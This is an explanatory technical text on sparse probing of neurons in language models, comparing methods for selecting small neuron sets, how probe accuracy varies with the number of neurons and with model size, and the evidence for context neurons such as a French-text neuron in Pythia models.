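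Dalvi and colleagues used a combination of L1 and L2 penalties called the elastic net. Their probes predicted many labels at once, such as all the parts of speech, so each neuron had one weight per label. To build a single ranking, they started with a small percentage and selected the neurons with the largest absolute weights for each label until these made up that percentage of the label's total absolute weight. They pooled the selected neurons into one list, then repeatedly raised the percentage and added the new neurons to the end, so each label's top neurons entered the list early. For instance, if a label's absolute weights are 5, 3, 1 and 1, its first neuron is enough for 50% of the total and its first two are enough for 80%.

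The ranking depends on the strengths of the two penalties, λ₁ and λ₂, which Dalvi and colleagues set by hand. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, automated the choice by maximising

$$S(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)=\tfrac12(A_t-A_b)-\tfrac12(A_z-A_l).$$

A_t and A_b are the probe's accuracies when it keeps only the top or the bottom 20% of neurons. A_z is the accuracy of a probe with no penalty, and A_l is the accuracy of the full penalised probe. The score is higher for penalties that rank the useful neurons at the top without reducing accuracy much. To find a minimal set, Durrani and colleagues then retrained the probe on the top-ranked neurons, adding another 1% of the neurons each time, until its accuracy was within half a percentage point of that of the probe trained on all neurons. In BERT, an early transformer from Google,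 a probe using 400 of the 9,984 hidden-state dimensions predicted parts of speech with 95.86% accuracy, compared with 96.04% using all of them.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a related method, adaptive thresholding, which retrains the probe as the set of neurons shrinks. It trains an elastic-net probe on a large set, keeps the neurons with the largest absolute weights, trains a new probe on those, and repeats until k = 1. Retraining matters because a neuron's weight depends on which others are available. One run also produces a probe for each k it reaches. In the toy layer, the method drops B first, leaving A and C. Going from two neurons to one is riskier because A and C have nearly equal weights, even though C is useless by itself, so the final neuron is worth comparing with the best one from a direct search over single neurons.

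Nonlinear models can also supply the scores. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) trained 100 small decision trees with the program XGBoost. Each tree repeatedly splits the examples by whether some neuron's activation exceeds a cutoff, and a neuron's score is the average improvement from the splits that use it. The method keeps every neuron with a non-zero score, so the researcher doesn't set k directly, but k can't exceed 700 because each tree has at most seven splits. Trees could classify the toy data perfectly from A alone by using three cutoffs. They are therefore good at finding informative neurons, but a high score doesn't show that a linear probe can use the neuron well.

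### Greedy search without retraining

Greedy search instead builds the set one neuron at a time. It starts with the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds the neuron that helps most alongside those already chosen. In the toy layer it would choose A (or B, which is equally good) and then C. Greedy search misses the best pair when that pair doesn't include the best single neuron. Suppose the layer also had a neuron D that matched y in 90% of cases, whatever the value of e. A greedy search with a linear probe would start with D, so at k = 2 it couldn't choose A and C, which together predict y perfectly.

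The search is also slow if every candidate set needs a new probe. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions in one layer would take 37,175 probes. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoided this with a probe that needs training only once. They modelled the activations for each value v of a feature as a multivariate Gaussian, with mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v, and used Bayes' rule to predict the value:

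$$p(v\mid a)=\frac{p(v)\,\mathcal N(a\mid\mu_v,\Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'}p(v')\,\mathcal N(a\mid\mu_{v'},\Sigma_{v'})}.$$

Deleting the other neurons' entries from μ_v and their rows and columns from Σ_v gives the probe for a smaller set of neurons. The greedy search can then score any candidate set almost instantly by the probability its probe assigns to the correct labels on held-out data. Across 36 languages, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that 35 of the 768 dimensions were enough, on average, to capture a reasonable amount of the information about a grammatical feature. For English verbs, two dimensions largely separated past from present tense.

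The Gaussian probe's drawback is its assumption that activations within each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Antverg and Belinkov found features for which the probe did worse than always guessing the most common value. MLP neurons are likely to fit the assumption worse than BERT's hidden-state dimensions, because GELU maps all strongly negative inputs to almost exactly zero, which creates a large spike in the distribution there. The Gaussian probe's boundary between classes can also be curved, so a linear probe may not match its accuracy on the same neurons.

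Antverg and Belinkov also tested each method's probe on the other method's ranking, because a probe's accuracy on its own ranking depends on the quality of both the probe and the ranking. With small sets of neurons, a linear probe did better with the Gaussian method's ranking than with the ranking from its own weights, but the reverse was true with larger sets. They suggest that greedy search checks every possibility for the first neuron but a shrinking share of the possible sets as it adds more.

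Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, kept the greedy search but replaced the Gaussians with a linear probe whose weights should work for any subset. They treated the subset C as an unknown and averaged over all the possibilities:

$$p_\theta(y\mid a)=\sum_{C}p(C)\,p_\theta(y\mid C,a).$$

With 768 dimensions this sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, so they trained the probe on a lower bound that sampling can estimate:

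$$\log p_\theta(y\mid a)\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{C\sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(y,C\mid a)\big]+H(q).$$

Here q is a distribution over subsets that is learned along with the probe, and the entropy term H(q) favors spreading q over many subsets. At each update, the method draws five subsets from q, zeroes the dimensions outside each subset, and adjusts the weights to predict the label from the remaining dimensions. In one version, q includes each dimension independently with its own learned probability. Another version first draws the subset size. After training, greedy selection runs with the weights held fixed.

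On 29 combinations of language and grammatical feature, both versions generally extracted more information than the Gaussian probe or a linear probe trained only on the full set. A run took minutes at most, compared with hours for retraining on every candidate set. But shared weights are a compromise, because a neuron's ideal weight can depend on which other neurons are in the set. In the toy layer, the ideal weight on C is −1 when the probe's inputs also include A or B, and zero when they include neither.

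### Optimal sparse probing

Unlike these methods, optimal sparse probing can, at least in principle, prove that it has found the best set of k neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took the algorithm from Bertsimas and colleagues, who had earlier described a version for regression in *Sparse Regression* (2019).

Let s be a list of zeros and ones that marks which neurons the probe may read, and let c(s) be the lowest loss it can reach with them, including an L2 penalty. Bertsimas and colleagues showed that c is convex if you let the entries of s take any value between 0 and 1. A convex function never dips below its tangent planes, so for any set s̃ that you have already tried and any other set s,

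$$c(s)\ \ge\ c(\tilde s)+\nabla c(\tilde s)\cdot(s-\tilde s).$$

Fitting a probe on one set therefore gives a lower bound on the loss of every other set. The slope for neuron j is

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial s_j}=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,(\alpha\cdot X_j)^2,$$

where X_j lists the neuron's activations on all examples and a larger γ means a weaker L2 penalty. The vector α comes from fitting the probe. Its entries are largest for the examples that the probe gets wrong, so the slope is steep for neurons whose activations line up with the current errors.

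The algorithm can find a neuron like C because C is strongly related to the mistakes of a probe that reads A, even though it is unrelated to the label. Suppose the algorithm starts with A and B, the penalty is negligible, and the loss is squared error, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The best prediction is then A/5, which leaves an error of y − A/5 = 0.8y − 0.2e. The average product of this error with A or with B is zero, but with C it is −0.8.

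The full procedure, known as a cutting-plane or outer-approximation algorithm, goes as follows:

1. Fit a probe on a starting set, such as the one that L1 selects, and record its tangent plane.
2. Use an integer-programming solver to find the set of at most k neurons with the lowest bound, taking the highest recorded plane as the bound for each set. No set can have a loss below the value it finds.
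3. Fit a probe on the proposed set and record its plane too.
4. Stop if the best loss so far matches the lower bound. Otherwise return to step 2.

The number of rounds grows exponentially in the worst case, but the algorithm can be fast in practice. On artificial data with 50,000 variables and k = 5, Bertsimas and colleagues reached a proven optimum in less than a minute. The algorithm typically finds the best set early and spends most of its time proving that no other set is better. Adding examples can shorten the run because it makes the right set easier to distinguish from the others.

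### How the methods compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared six ways of choosing neurons. The table shows F1 on held-out data, averaged over all combinations of model and feature, using the best layer for each.

| Method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
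| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1-penalised weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

At k = 1, all sensible scoring methods perform about equally well. Optimal probing is slightly ahead from k = 2 to k = 5, and L1 is ahead from k = 6. Mean difference is never more than 1.6 points behind the best method and is about 180 times faster than optimal probing. Mutual information takes over 100 times as long as mean difference and performs slightly worse.

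Optimal probing can lose to L1 in the table, despite being provably optimal, partly because it minimises a different quantity from the one in the table. It looks for the k neurons that give the lowest training loss for a support vector machine, a linear classifier with the loss max(0, 1 − y(w·a + b)) and an L2 penalty. Gurnee and colleagues often had to set this penalty fairly high to speed up the search. The table instead gives F1 on new data for a logistic regression retrained on the selected neurons. They also stopped each search after one minute, which was often too short to prove that the set was optimal at larger k.

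More seriously, optimal probing searched only the 50 neurons with the highest mean difference. That is still a hard search, with 537 million possible sets of eight, but 50 neurons are just 0.3% of a layer in the largest model. Proving that a set is the best among these 50 doesn't show that it is better than sets that include any of the other 16,334. A neuron like C, with a mean difference of zero, would have been excluded before the search, even though optimal probing is the algorithm best equipped to find it.

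The other methods worked from the top 1,024 neurons by mean difference, so they would have missed C as well. The near-tie in the table therefore shows that the methods agree about neurons that already score well individually, but not how much searching the whole layer would help. If the random neurons also came from the filtered 1,024, as the paper's description suggests, their surprisingly high scores are partly due to the filter. Picking the best layer for each feature raises those scores further.

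Newer solvers may make the filter unnecessary. They use branch and bound, which splits the problem by whether a given variable is in the set, computes a lower bound for each branch, and discards any branch that can't beat the best set found so far. Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025), in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, made the bounds much faster to compute. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) tested such a solver on artificial data with up to 16,000 variables and k = 10, nearly the size of a full layer in Gurnee and colleagues' largest model. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) reports further speedups of 10 to 100 times, and its method can also list all the sets that do almost as well as the best one. Neuron activations may be more strongly correlated than the artificial data in these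 tests, which would make the search harder.

### Choosing a method

Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for covering a wide range of k, and optimal probing when a formal guarantee is needed. They also suggest using a fast score to find promising neurons and layers, then an optimal search to refine the result. The F-statistic takes practically the same compute as mean difference and is the safer choice when neurons differ a lot in scale. The Gaussian and latent-variable probes are most attractive for hidden-state dimensions, where there are few enough candidates for greedy search to be practical.

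The choice of method also depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Someone looking for individual neurons to study can start with mean difference, and a full search at k = 1 takes little compute. Missing a neuron that helps predict the feature only in combination with others matters little here, because that neuron carries no information about the feature by itself. But someone who wants to claim that no set of eight neurons in a layer predicts a feature well needs a method that can find such neurons, and a filter based on mean difference would discard them.

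Random neurons are a useful baseline for any selection method. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which looks for neurons that predict factual errors in a model's answers, compared each selected set with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons from every layer. On the TriviaQA dataset, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and set size, but results varied on a second dataset, TruthfulQA. The advantage was clearest for very small sets, and a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal, so careful selection is most valuable when k is small.

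When k is small, the neurons selected also depend on which examples are in the training data, especially when neurons are correlated. To address this, *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) repeated the selection 15 times and kept only units selected at least 12 times. Depending on which model wrote the text, this left 45 to 62 of 9,216 hidden-state dimensions, and a probe using only these detected AI-written text with 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy.

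## How accuracy changes with k and with model size

An accuracy curve plots a probe's held-out performance against k, the number of units the probe uses. Suppose a probe detects AI-written text with about 90% accuracy from a few dozen units. To judge that result, one also needs to know how well a probe would do with every unit, which gives the curve a ceiling, and with a few dozen units picked at random, which gives it a floor.

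### The ceiling and the floor

A dense probe's accuracy serves as a ceiling for sparse probes. If a dense probe for some feature reaches an F1 of only 0.70, an eight-neuron probe with an F1 of 0.68 captures nearly all the information that a linear probe can extract, despite its low score. The ceiling can be slightly too low, because a probe with thousands of weights may overfit. Durrani and colleagues predicted parts of speech from XLNet, another early transformer, with 96.49% accuracy using 400 hidden-state dimensions and 96.13% using all 9,984.

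The baseline is a probe on randomly chosen neurons, and its accuracy is high and rises with k. When Gurnee and colleagues compared methods for selecting neurons, the best method's lead over random selection shrank from 0.26 in F1 at k = 1 to 0.15 at k = 8. So an increase in accuracy with k doesn't by itself show that the added neurons are specifically related to the feature.

Vedant Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied why random subsets do so well in image models in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. (Neel Nanda, who worked on sparse probing, is a different researcher.) In ResNet50, a standard image classifier, a probe on a random 20% of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a dataset with ten kinds of object. It hardly mattered which units were picked. Once the subsets were large enough, k random units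 did about as well as the first k principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. A random subset therefore captured about as much useful variation as k numbers could.

However, the floor depends heavily on the task. Reaching 90% of the full layer's accuracy took a random 10% of ResNet50's units on CIFAR10, but 80% when classifying 102 kinds of flower. Researchers therefore need to measure the floor separately for each feature and each model, since Nanda and colleagues found much less redundancy when they retrained a model with a narrower layer.

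To compare model sizes, Gurnee and colleagues used a different baseline, random projections. They multiplied a layer's activations by a random matrix with k columns and trained a probe on the resulting k numbers, each of which mixes all the neurons in the layer. This baseline tests whether a few well-chosen neurons predict better than a few arbitrary directions, whereas a baseline of random neurons tests whether it matters which neurons the probe reads. The comparison with random projections favors the neurons, because only the neurons were chosen for their relation to the label. For compound words such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues also ran a fairer version. They compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best directions in a randomly mixed copy of the same layer, and the neurons still predicted better.

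F1 also has a floor of its own. A probe that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of positive examples, so its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

In Gurnee and colleagues' datasets, about 11% of the examples are positive for a typical programming language and 50% for a person's gender. A probe that always answered "yes" would get an F1 of 0.20 on the first and 0.67 on the second. An F1 of 0.7 from one neuron would therefore be strong evidence for a Python neuron but almost none for a gender neuron.

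### Flat, rising and slow curves

For some concepts, accuracy is near its maximum at k = 1 and stays there as k increases. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons this accurate for French text and for code in the programming language Go. For other concepts, including many compound words, accuracy rises over the first few neurons and then levels off. For a third group, it keeps rising over hundreds of neurons.

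The number of neurons "needed" for a feature depends partly on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. For CCG supertagging, which labels each word with its detailed grammatical role, the minimal set that Durrani and colleagues found in BERT had 1,500 dimensions when accuracy had to be within half a percentage point of the full set's, but 698 when it could be two points lower. For part-of-speech tagging, the minimal sets had 400 and 250 dimensions. Detailed syntax takes more dimensions at both tolerances, but neither tolerance gives a natural count of the dimensions that carry it.

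Gurnee and colleagues thought that the logistic loss might show how many neurons the model uses for a feature. F1 depends only on which side of the cutoff each example falls, while the loss also depends on how far it falls from the cutoff. That distance may matter, because a feature is hard for a later layer to use if its weakest true activation is barely above its strongest false one. For compound words in the first layers of Pythia 1B, the loss fell as a power law as k grew, then stopped falling at a fairly sharp kink, which they suggested might mark the true number of neurons. But the loss also had a kink when they mixed the neurons into random directions, where no small set of coordinates should be special, so the kink may instead reflect the difficulty of the task or the amount of data.

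### When one neuron fails and several succeed

A low F1 at k = 1 and a high F1 at k = 5 suggests superposition, in which several polysemantic neurons each respond to the feature and to many other things, and only their combination is specific to the feature. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the feature could also be a union of narrower features, such as "athlete" in a model with separate neurons for baseball players, soccer players and so on. Or it could be a composition of broader features, such as "living female soccer player" in a model with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer players.

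A small calculation shows how alike the curves can look. For the union, suppose that five sports are equally common among athletes and each sport has one perfect neuron. For the composition, suppose that each of the three properties holds independently for half of the people in the dataset and has one perfect neuron.

| Neurons read | Union: precision | Union: recall | Union: F1 | Composition: precision | Composition: recall | Composition: F1 |
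|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – | – |

F1 rises steadily with k for both the union and the composition, but their individual neurons differ in precision and recall. Each neuron in the union fires only for athletes but misses most of them, so it has perfect precision and low recall. Each neuron in the composition fires for every living female soccer player but also for many other people, so it has perfect recall and low precision.

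Superposition can produce the same numbers as composition. If three polysemantic neurons all fire on "social security" and each also fires on a different set of unrelated phrases, each neuron alone has high recall and low precision, but the three together are specific. Gurnee and colleagues' compound-word neurons all had higher recall than precision, which rules out a simple union but is consistent with both superposition and composition.

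A co-activation test, which counts how many of the selected neurons are active at once on examples that have the feature, has the same limits. In a union, a soccer player activates the soccer neuron but not the others. In superposition, the neurons activate together. Gurnee and colleagues found that only one of their athlete neurons activated for each athlete, so that case was a union. But the neurons in a composition also activate together, because a living female soccer player activates the neurons for all three features, so the test can't distinguish composition from superposition.

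The test can also miss that a feature is a union of narrower ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over a whole passage for features such as language. If one neuron fires on French nouns and another on French verbs, nearly every French passage will activate both, and the pair will look like superposition until someone checks individual tokens. The test also can't detect a combination whose parts are in different layers, because each probe uses activations from only one layer.

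Distinguishing composition from superposition requires looking at what each neuron does when the feature is absent. Composition is the better explanation if the neuron's other activations form a category that a person can name, such as living people, and superposition is better if they seem unrelated. Deciding between them takes judgement and a broad sample of text. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the athlete neurons' activations for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of the neurons responded to anything about a particular sport, and that the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

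These three explanations do not cover every case. In the toy layer with neurons A, B and C, the second useful neuron carried no information about the label and only cancelled noise in the first. Several noisy copies of one feature would also make accuracy rise with k, because averaging them reduces the noise.

### Word classes and a lookup table

Dalvi and colleagues found a couple of important units for months of the year and several dozen for nouns. For each label, they counted the top units that together made up 25% of the total absolute probe weight. Durrani and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in transformers, where probes needed few hidden-state dimensions for interjections and the word "to" but many for plural proper nouns.

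Models may represent closed classes of words with fewer neurons than open ones, but the labels also differ in how many words they cover. A probe can identify months by recognising twelve words, but would have to recognise thousands to identify nouns the same way. If the probe partly works by recognising words, the number of neurons it needs reflects the size of the vocabulary as much as how the model represents "noun".

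The baseline in Dalvi and colleagues' experiments makes this a serious possibility. It is a lookup table, built without the model, that gives each word its most frequent tag and gives unknown words the most frequent tag overall. The table below compares the baseline's accuracy, in per cent, with that of probes on translation models. The last two columns are for probes retrained on only the highest- or lowest-ranked 20% of units.

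| Task | Lookup table | All units | Top 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French parts of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 91.1 | 81.8 |
| English parts of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| German parts of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| English semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 | 87.8 | 80.8 |
| French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 80.6 | 75.1 |
| German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 |

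The probe with all units beats the lookup table by only 0.4 to 5.9 points, except on French morphology, where it is less accurate than the table. With the top 20% of units, it is less accurate on four of the six tasks. Most of the accuracy could therefore come from word identity, and only the small remaining part clearly requires context. The evidence that the units represent grammatical categories is strongest for German parts of speech and English semantic tags, where the probe beats the table even with only the top 20% of units.

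Durrani and colleagues tested more directly whether probes memorise words. They gave every distinct word a random label, so a probe could succeed only by recognising words. The probe got about 82% of these labels right with all of BERT's dimensions and about 64% with the 400 selected dimensions, while its accuracy on real parts of speech barely changed. Restricting k therefore reduces memorisation considerably, but much of it remains.

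Accuracy also depends on whether the researcher retrains the probe for each k or trains one probe on all units and then sets most of its inputs to zero. For English parts of speech, Dalvi and colleagues' probe scored 15.8% when all but the bottom 10% of units were zeroed, but 80.6% after retraining on those same units. Zeroing without retraining mostly shows which units that probe relied on, so it makes information look far more concentrated than it is.

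### Falsehood and grammaticality

Gurnee and colleagues hoped to find a neuron for falsehood. On CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements with true and false completions, probes with few neurons did poorly. Performance improved until k reached about 1,024, where the probe was 90% accurate on the best layer. This gradual improvement is evidence against a dedicated falsehood neuron, at least in the models and layers they tested.

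The researchers doubted that even the large probe had detected truth. False completions are usually unexpected, so the probe may have picked up what they called "confusion or dissonance". Testing statements whose false version is the familiar one, such as popular misconceptions, would help separate falsehood from unexpectedness. The main experiments gave the probe only the 1,024 neurons with the highest mean difference. If the falsehood experiment used the same filter, the gains may have stopped at 1,024 because the probe had no more neurons to use.

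Accuracy also rose slowly with k for prefixes and suffixes, which depend only on the current token, but Gurnee and colleagues explained this differently. They proposed that the token's embedding, the vector the model starts with, already contains this information, so MLP neurons don't have to recompute it.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* seems at first to show the opposite, that a handful of units can predict a high-level property. The training examples were 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, plus damaged copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The test set was BLiMP, which pairs sentences such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". For each of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, an L1-penalised probe selected hidden-state dimensions from across all layers. Even when it kept only 0.01% of them, about 4 to 16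 depending on the model, a probe retrained on those dimensions worked well.

The study also tested probes on 30 random sets of dimensions of each size, and these performed better than chance too. The selected dimensions had the largest advantage over random ones when the sets were smallest. Even probes on a whole layer had only about a 71% to 79% chance of scoring a random acceptable sentence above a random unacceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. The results suggest that information about grammaticality is widespread, but that some dimensions have much more of it than others. This is a weaker claim than the paper's suggestion that grammaticality may be localised to a handful of units. The study probed hidden-state dimensions, so the finding may not apply to MLP neurons.

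### From 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Gurnee and colleagues studied how sparsity changes with model size in seven Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI had trained on the same data in the same order. They used adaptive thresholding to reduce k from 256 to 1. For each model, they took the held-out F1 of the best layer and averaged it over related features.

On average, probes needed fewer neurons in larger models. This trend was clear for programming languages and for facts about people, such as occupation, but nearly absent for parts of speech and compound words. For some of the simplest features of the text itself, a group that includes capital letters and digits, probes needed fewer neurons in the smallest models. Individual features were more erratic than the averages. Some gained a dedicated neuron at a certain size, some lost theirs, and many stayed the same or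 varied without a clear pattern. With only one trained model per size, we can't tell whether a jump for a single feature comes from scale or from chance in training.

The comparison also favours large models in a few ways. The smallest Pythia has 6 layers of 2,048 neurons and the largest has 32 layers of 16,384, so the best single neuron is chosen from 12,288 candidates in the smallest model and 524,288 in the largest. Choosing the best layer by its held-out score raises that score a little, and more so when there are more layers. The same k is a smaller share of a layer in a larger model, since 256 neurons are 12.5% of a layer in the smallest and 1.6% in the largest. None of this would explain why programming languages became sparser while parts of speech did not, so the difference between features is better evidence than the average trend.

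### Quantization and neuron splitting

Gurnee and colleagues proposed two explanations, which imply opposite effects. One is the quantization hypothesis, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to explain why loss falls smoothly as models get larger. ("Quantization" here does not mean storing weights at lower precision.) They suppose that knowledge consists of discrete skills, or quanta, which a model either has or lacks, and that models learn the most frequently useful skills first.

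The smooth curve follows from how often the skills are useful. Let the j-th most common skill be useful with a frequency proportional to 1/j^(α+1). If a model has learned the first n skills, its avoidable loss comes from the rest:

$$L_n - L_\infty \ \propto\ \sum_{j>n} \frac{1}{j^{\alpha+1}} \ \approx\ \frac{1}{\alpha\, n^{\alpha}}.$$

As *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes, the theory also assumes that every skill takes the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters can then learn N/C skills, and its avoidable loss is proportional to N^(−α). If α were 0.5, a network 100 times larger (roughly the span of the Pythia sweep) would have a tenth of the avoidable loss. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. They also used gradients to sort a language model's predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly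 followed the power law the theory requires.

Applied to neurons, the hypothesis suggests that even a small model has learned parts of speech and common compound words, so extra size changes little. Facts about people are rarer, and only larger models have the capacity to learn them. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that a skill also needs enough examples in the training data. Because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text, some features should be too rare for any of them to learn, whatever their size.

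This argument has a gap, though, because the quantization hypothesis concerns whether a model has a skill, while an accuracy curve shows how many neurons a probe needs. If a small model has no good neuron for Python but a dense probe detects Python perfectly, the information is already there and only becomes more concentrated with size. A newly learned skill should raise the dense probe's accuracy as well as the accuracy at k = 1. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also objects that the hypothesis usually treats skills as independent, which leaves out skills that build on one another.

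The other explanation is neuron splitting, in which a larger model replaces one broad neuron with several narrow ones. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a small model might have one neuron for all text in capital letters, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. A probe for "all capitals" would then need several neurons, and its curve would look like the one for athletes. The larger model would seem less sparse by this label, although each of its neurons might be more specific.

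Splitting and quantization are compatible, since telling shouting from abbreviations is itself a rarer skill that a larger model could learn later. Gurnee and colleagues suggested testing for splitting directly by running a small and a large model on the same text and trying to predict the small model's broad neuron from the sum of a few neurons in the large one. They left this test for future work, so splitting was their interpretation of the curves, which they had not confirmed in individual neurons.

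*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) provides some independent support for the idea that neurons become narrower as models grow. It counted the two- and three-token sequences that reliably activated each neuron, and found that neurons in larger models responded to fewer of them. The number of three-token sequences with a dedicated neuron rose sharply at 30 billion parameters. These results don't show that the narrow neurons came from splitting broad ones.

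### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have repeated the sweep on larger or newer models. Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings to carry over to GPT-4, but acknowledged that they had tested only one model family and that their largest model was less than a tenth the size of the frontier models of 2023. Durrani and colleagues had compared four early models and found no relation between a model's size and the number of hidden-state dimensions it needed. Newer studies look at how many neurons a model uses for a task rather than how many a probe needs, but they are still relevant to whether a few neurons can be enough.

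Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tracked subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia 1B and ten versions of Pythia 410M. They ranked the MLP neurons active at the subject by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, then looked for the smallest top-ranked set that passed two tests. Replacing the set's activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Swapping in the activations from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number had to move the preference at least halfway to the model's preference on that sentence.

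The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, when it depended on a large, diffuse set of neurons. The set then tended to shrink until about halfway through training, although accuracy did not improve. The decline was uneven in Pythia 1B, which used 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Yao and colleagues trimmed the final model's circuit further and found that 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the agreement signal. The number of neurons behind a behaviour can therefore change a lot while model size is fixed and accuracy is roughly constant. Gurnee and colleagues compared only finished models, so they could not separate the effect of size from the effect of how far this reorganisation had gone in each model.

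Arora and colleagues needed about 100 MLP neurons to control agreement in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. The figure of 18 for Pythia 1B came from a study that used different sentences and different criteria for success, so the higher number doesn't show that larger models are less sparse.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found an even smaller group, six neurons that make a model choose "an" before a vowel. Switching them off disrupted the choice, while keeping them on and switching off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers preserved it. Each of the six is in a different layer, so a sparse probe trained on any one layer could find at most one of them, whatever the value of k.

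## Context neurons and the case for monosemanticity

The single neurons that accurately predict French text and Go code are context neurons, which are active throughout text of one kind. Gurnee and colleagues expected context features to have dedicated neurons. A feature for French helps a model predict almost every token in a French passage, so interference from other features would worsen many predictions. A model may also have to estimate how likely a passage is to be French from many small clues, and a graded quantity like this is harder to store in superposition than one that is simply present or absent.

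### Finding a neuron for French

Gurnee and colleagues used European Parliament debates in nine languages, GitHub files in nine programming languages, and documents from nine parts of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. They took a random stretch of 512 tokens from each debate to avoid clues at the start of the document. For code, they skipped the first 50 tokens, which are often licence text. They then averaged each neuron's activation over the stretch and looked for the neuron whose average best predicted the label.

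Averaging hides what happens on individual tokens. If a quarter of the tokens in a French text are nouns, a neuron with an activation of 4 on every noun and 0 on everything else has the same average as a neuron with an activation of 1 on every token. To distinguish such cases, Gurnee and colleagues then recorded the chosen neurons' activations on each token. They found neurons that were active on French tokens in general, and others that were active across Go code or US patent documents.

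Gurnee and colleagues also compared the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but one neuron in the seventh layer of Pythia 1B is active on "return" only in Go code. A lookup table of words can explain much of a probe's accuracy on parts of speech, but it could not distinguish "return" in Go from "return" in other languages. The neuron must therefore depend on the surrounding text, and they suggest that it helps the model tell apart identical tokens with different uses.

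### Removing the neuron

Next they set a context neuron to zero on every token and measured the change in the model's loss. This raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. If the loss started at 3 nats (the unit of cross-entropy), an 8% increase would cut the typical probability of the correct next token by about a fifth, and a 0.2% increase would cut it by about 0.6%.

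Setting the neuron to zero barely changed the loss on other kinds of text. This adds little to the evidence from activations, because the neuron is already near zero on English text, so setting it to zero there can't change much. The rise in loss on French text is more informative, because a neuron could be active on French without contributing to the model's predictions.

The larger model has 524,288 neurons, 43 times as many as the smaller model's 12,288, and removing one neuron from it has an effect about 40 times smaller. The match may be a coincidence, since it rests on two models and a rounded figure, but it is consistent with a larger model spreading the processing of French across more neurons. These could be near-copies, or narrower neurons that result from neuron splitting. Later layers might also compensate for the removed neuron. Removing one neuron can't distinguish these possibilities,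 because the effect would be small in each case.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, removed neurons in groups instead. For English, Spanish, Chinese and code, they selected the 2% of a model's neurons whose activity was most concentrated on that kind of text (about 9,000 neurons in the largest model) and set them to zero. Compared with removing equally many random neurons, this raised the loss on the matching text by an average of 1.82 nats in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 2.19 in a 3-billion one and 3.37 in a 7-billion one. The models come from different developers, so size may not explain the trend. Still, neurons that favour one language clearly matter together in models of a size where removing a single French neuron did almost nothing.

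### Is the French neuron monosemantic?

Calling the French neuron monosemantic requires four claims:

1. The neuron is active on French tokens in general, and not only on some type of French token.
2. It is inactive on text that isn't French.
3. No rare, unrelated feature activates it.
4. "French" describes what activates it better than any other category does.

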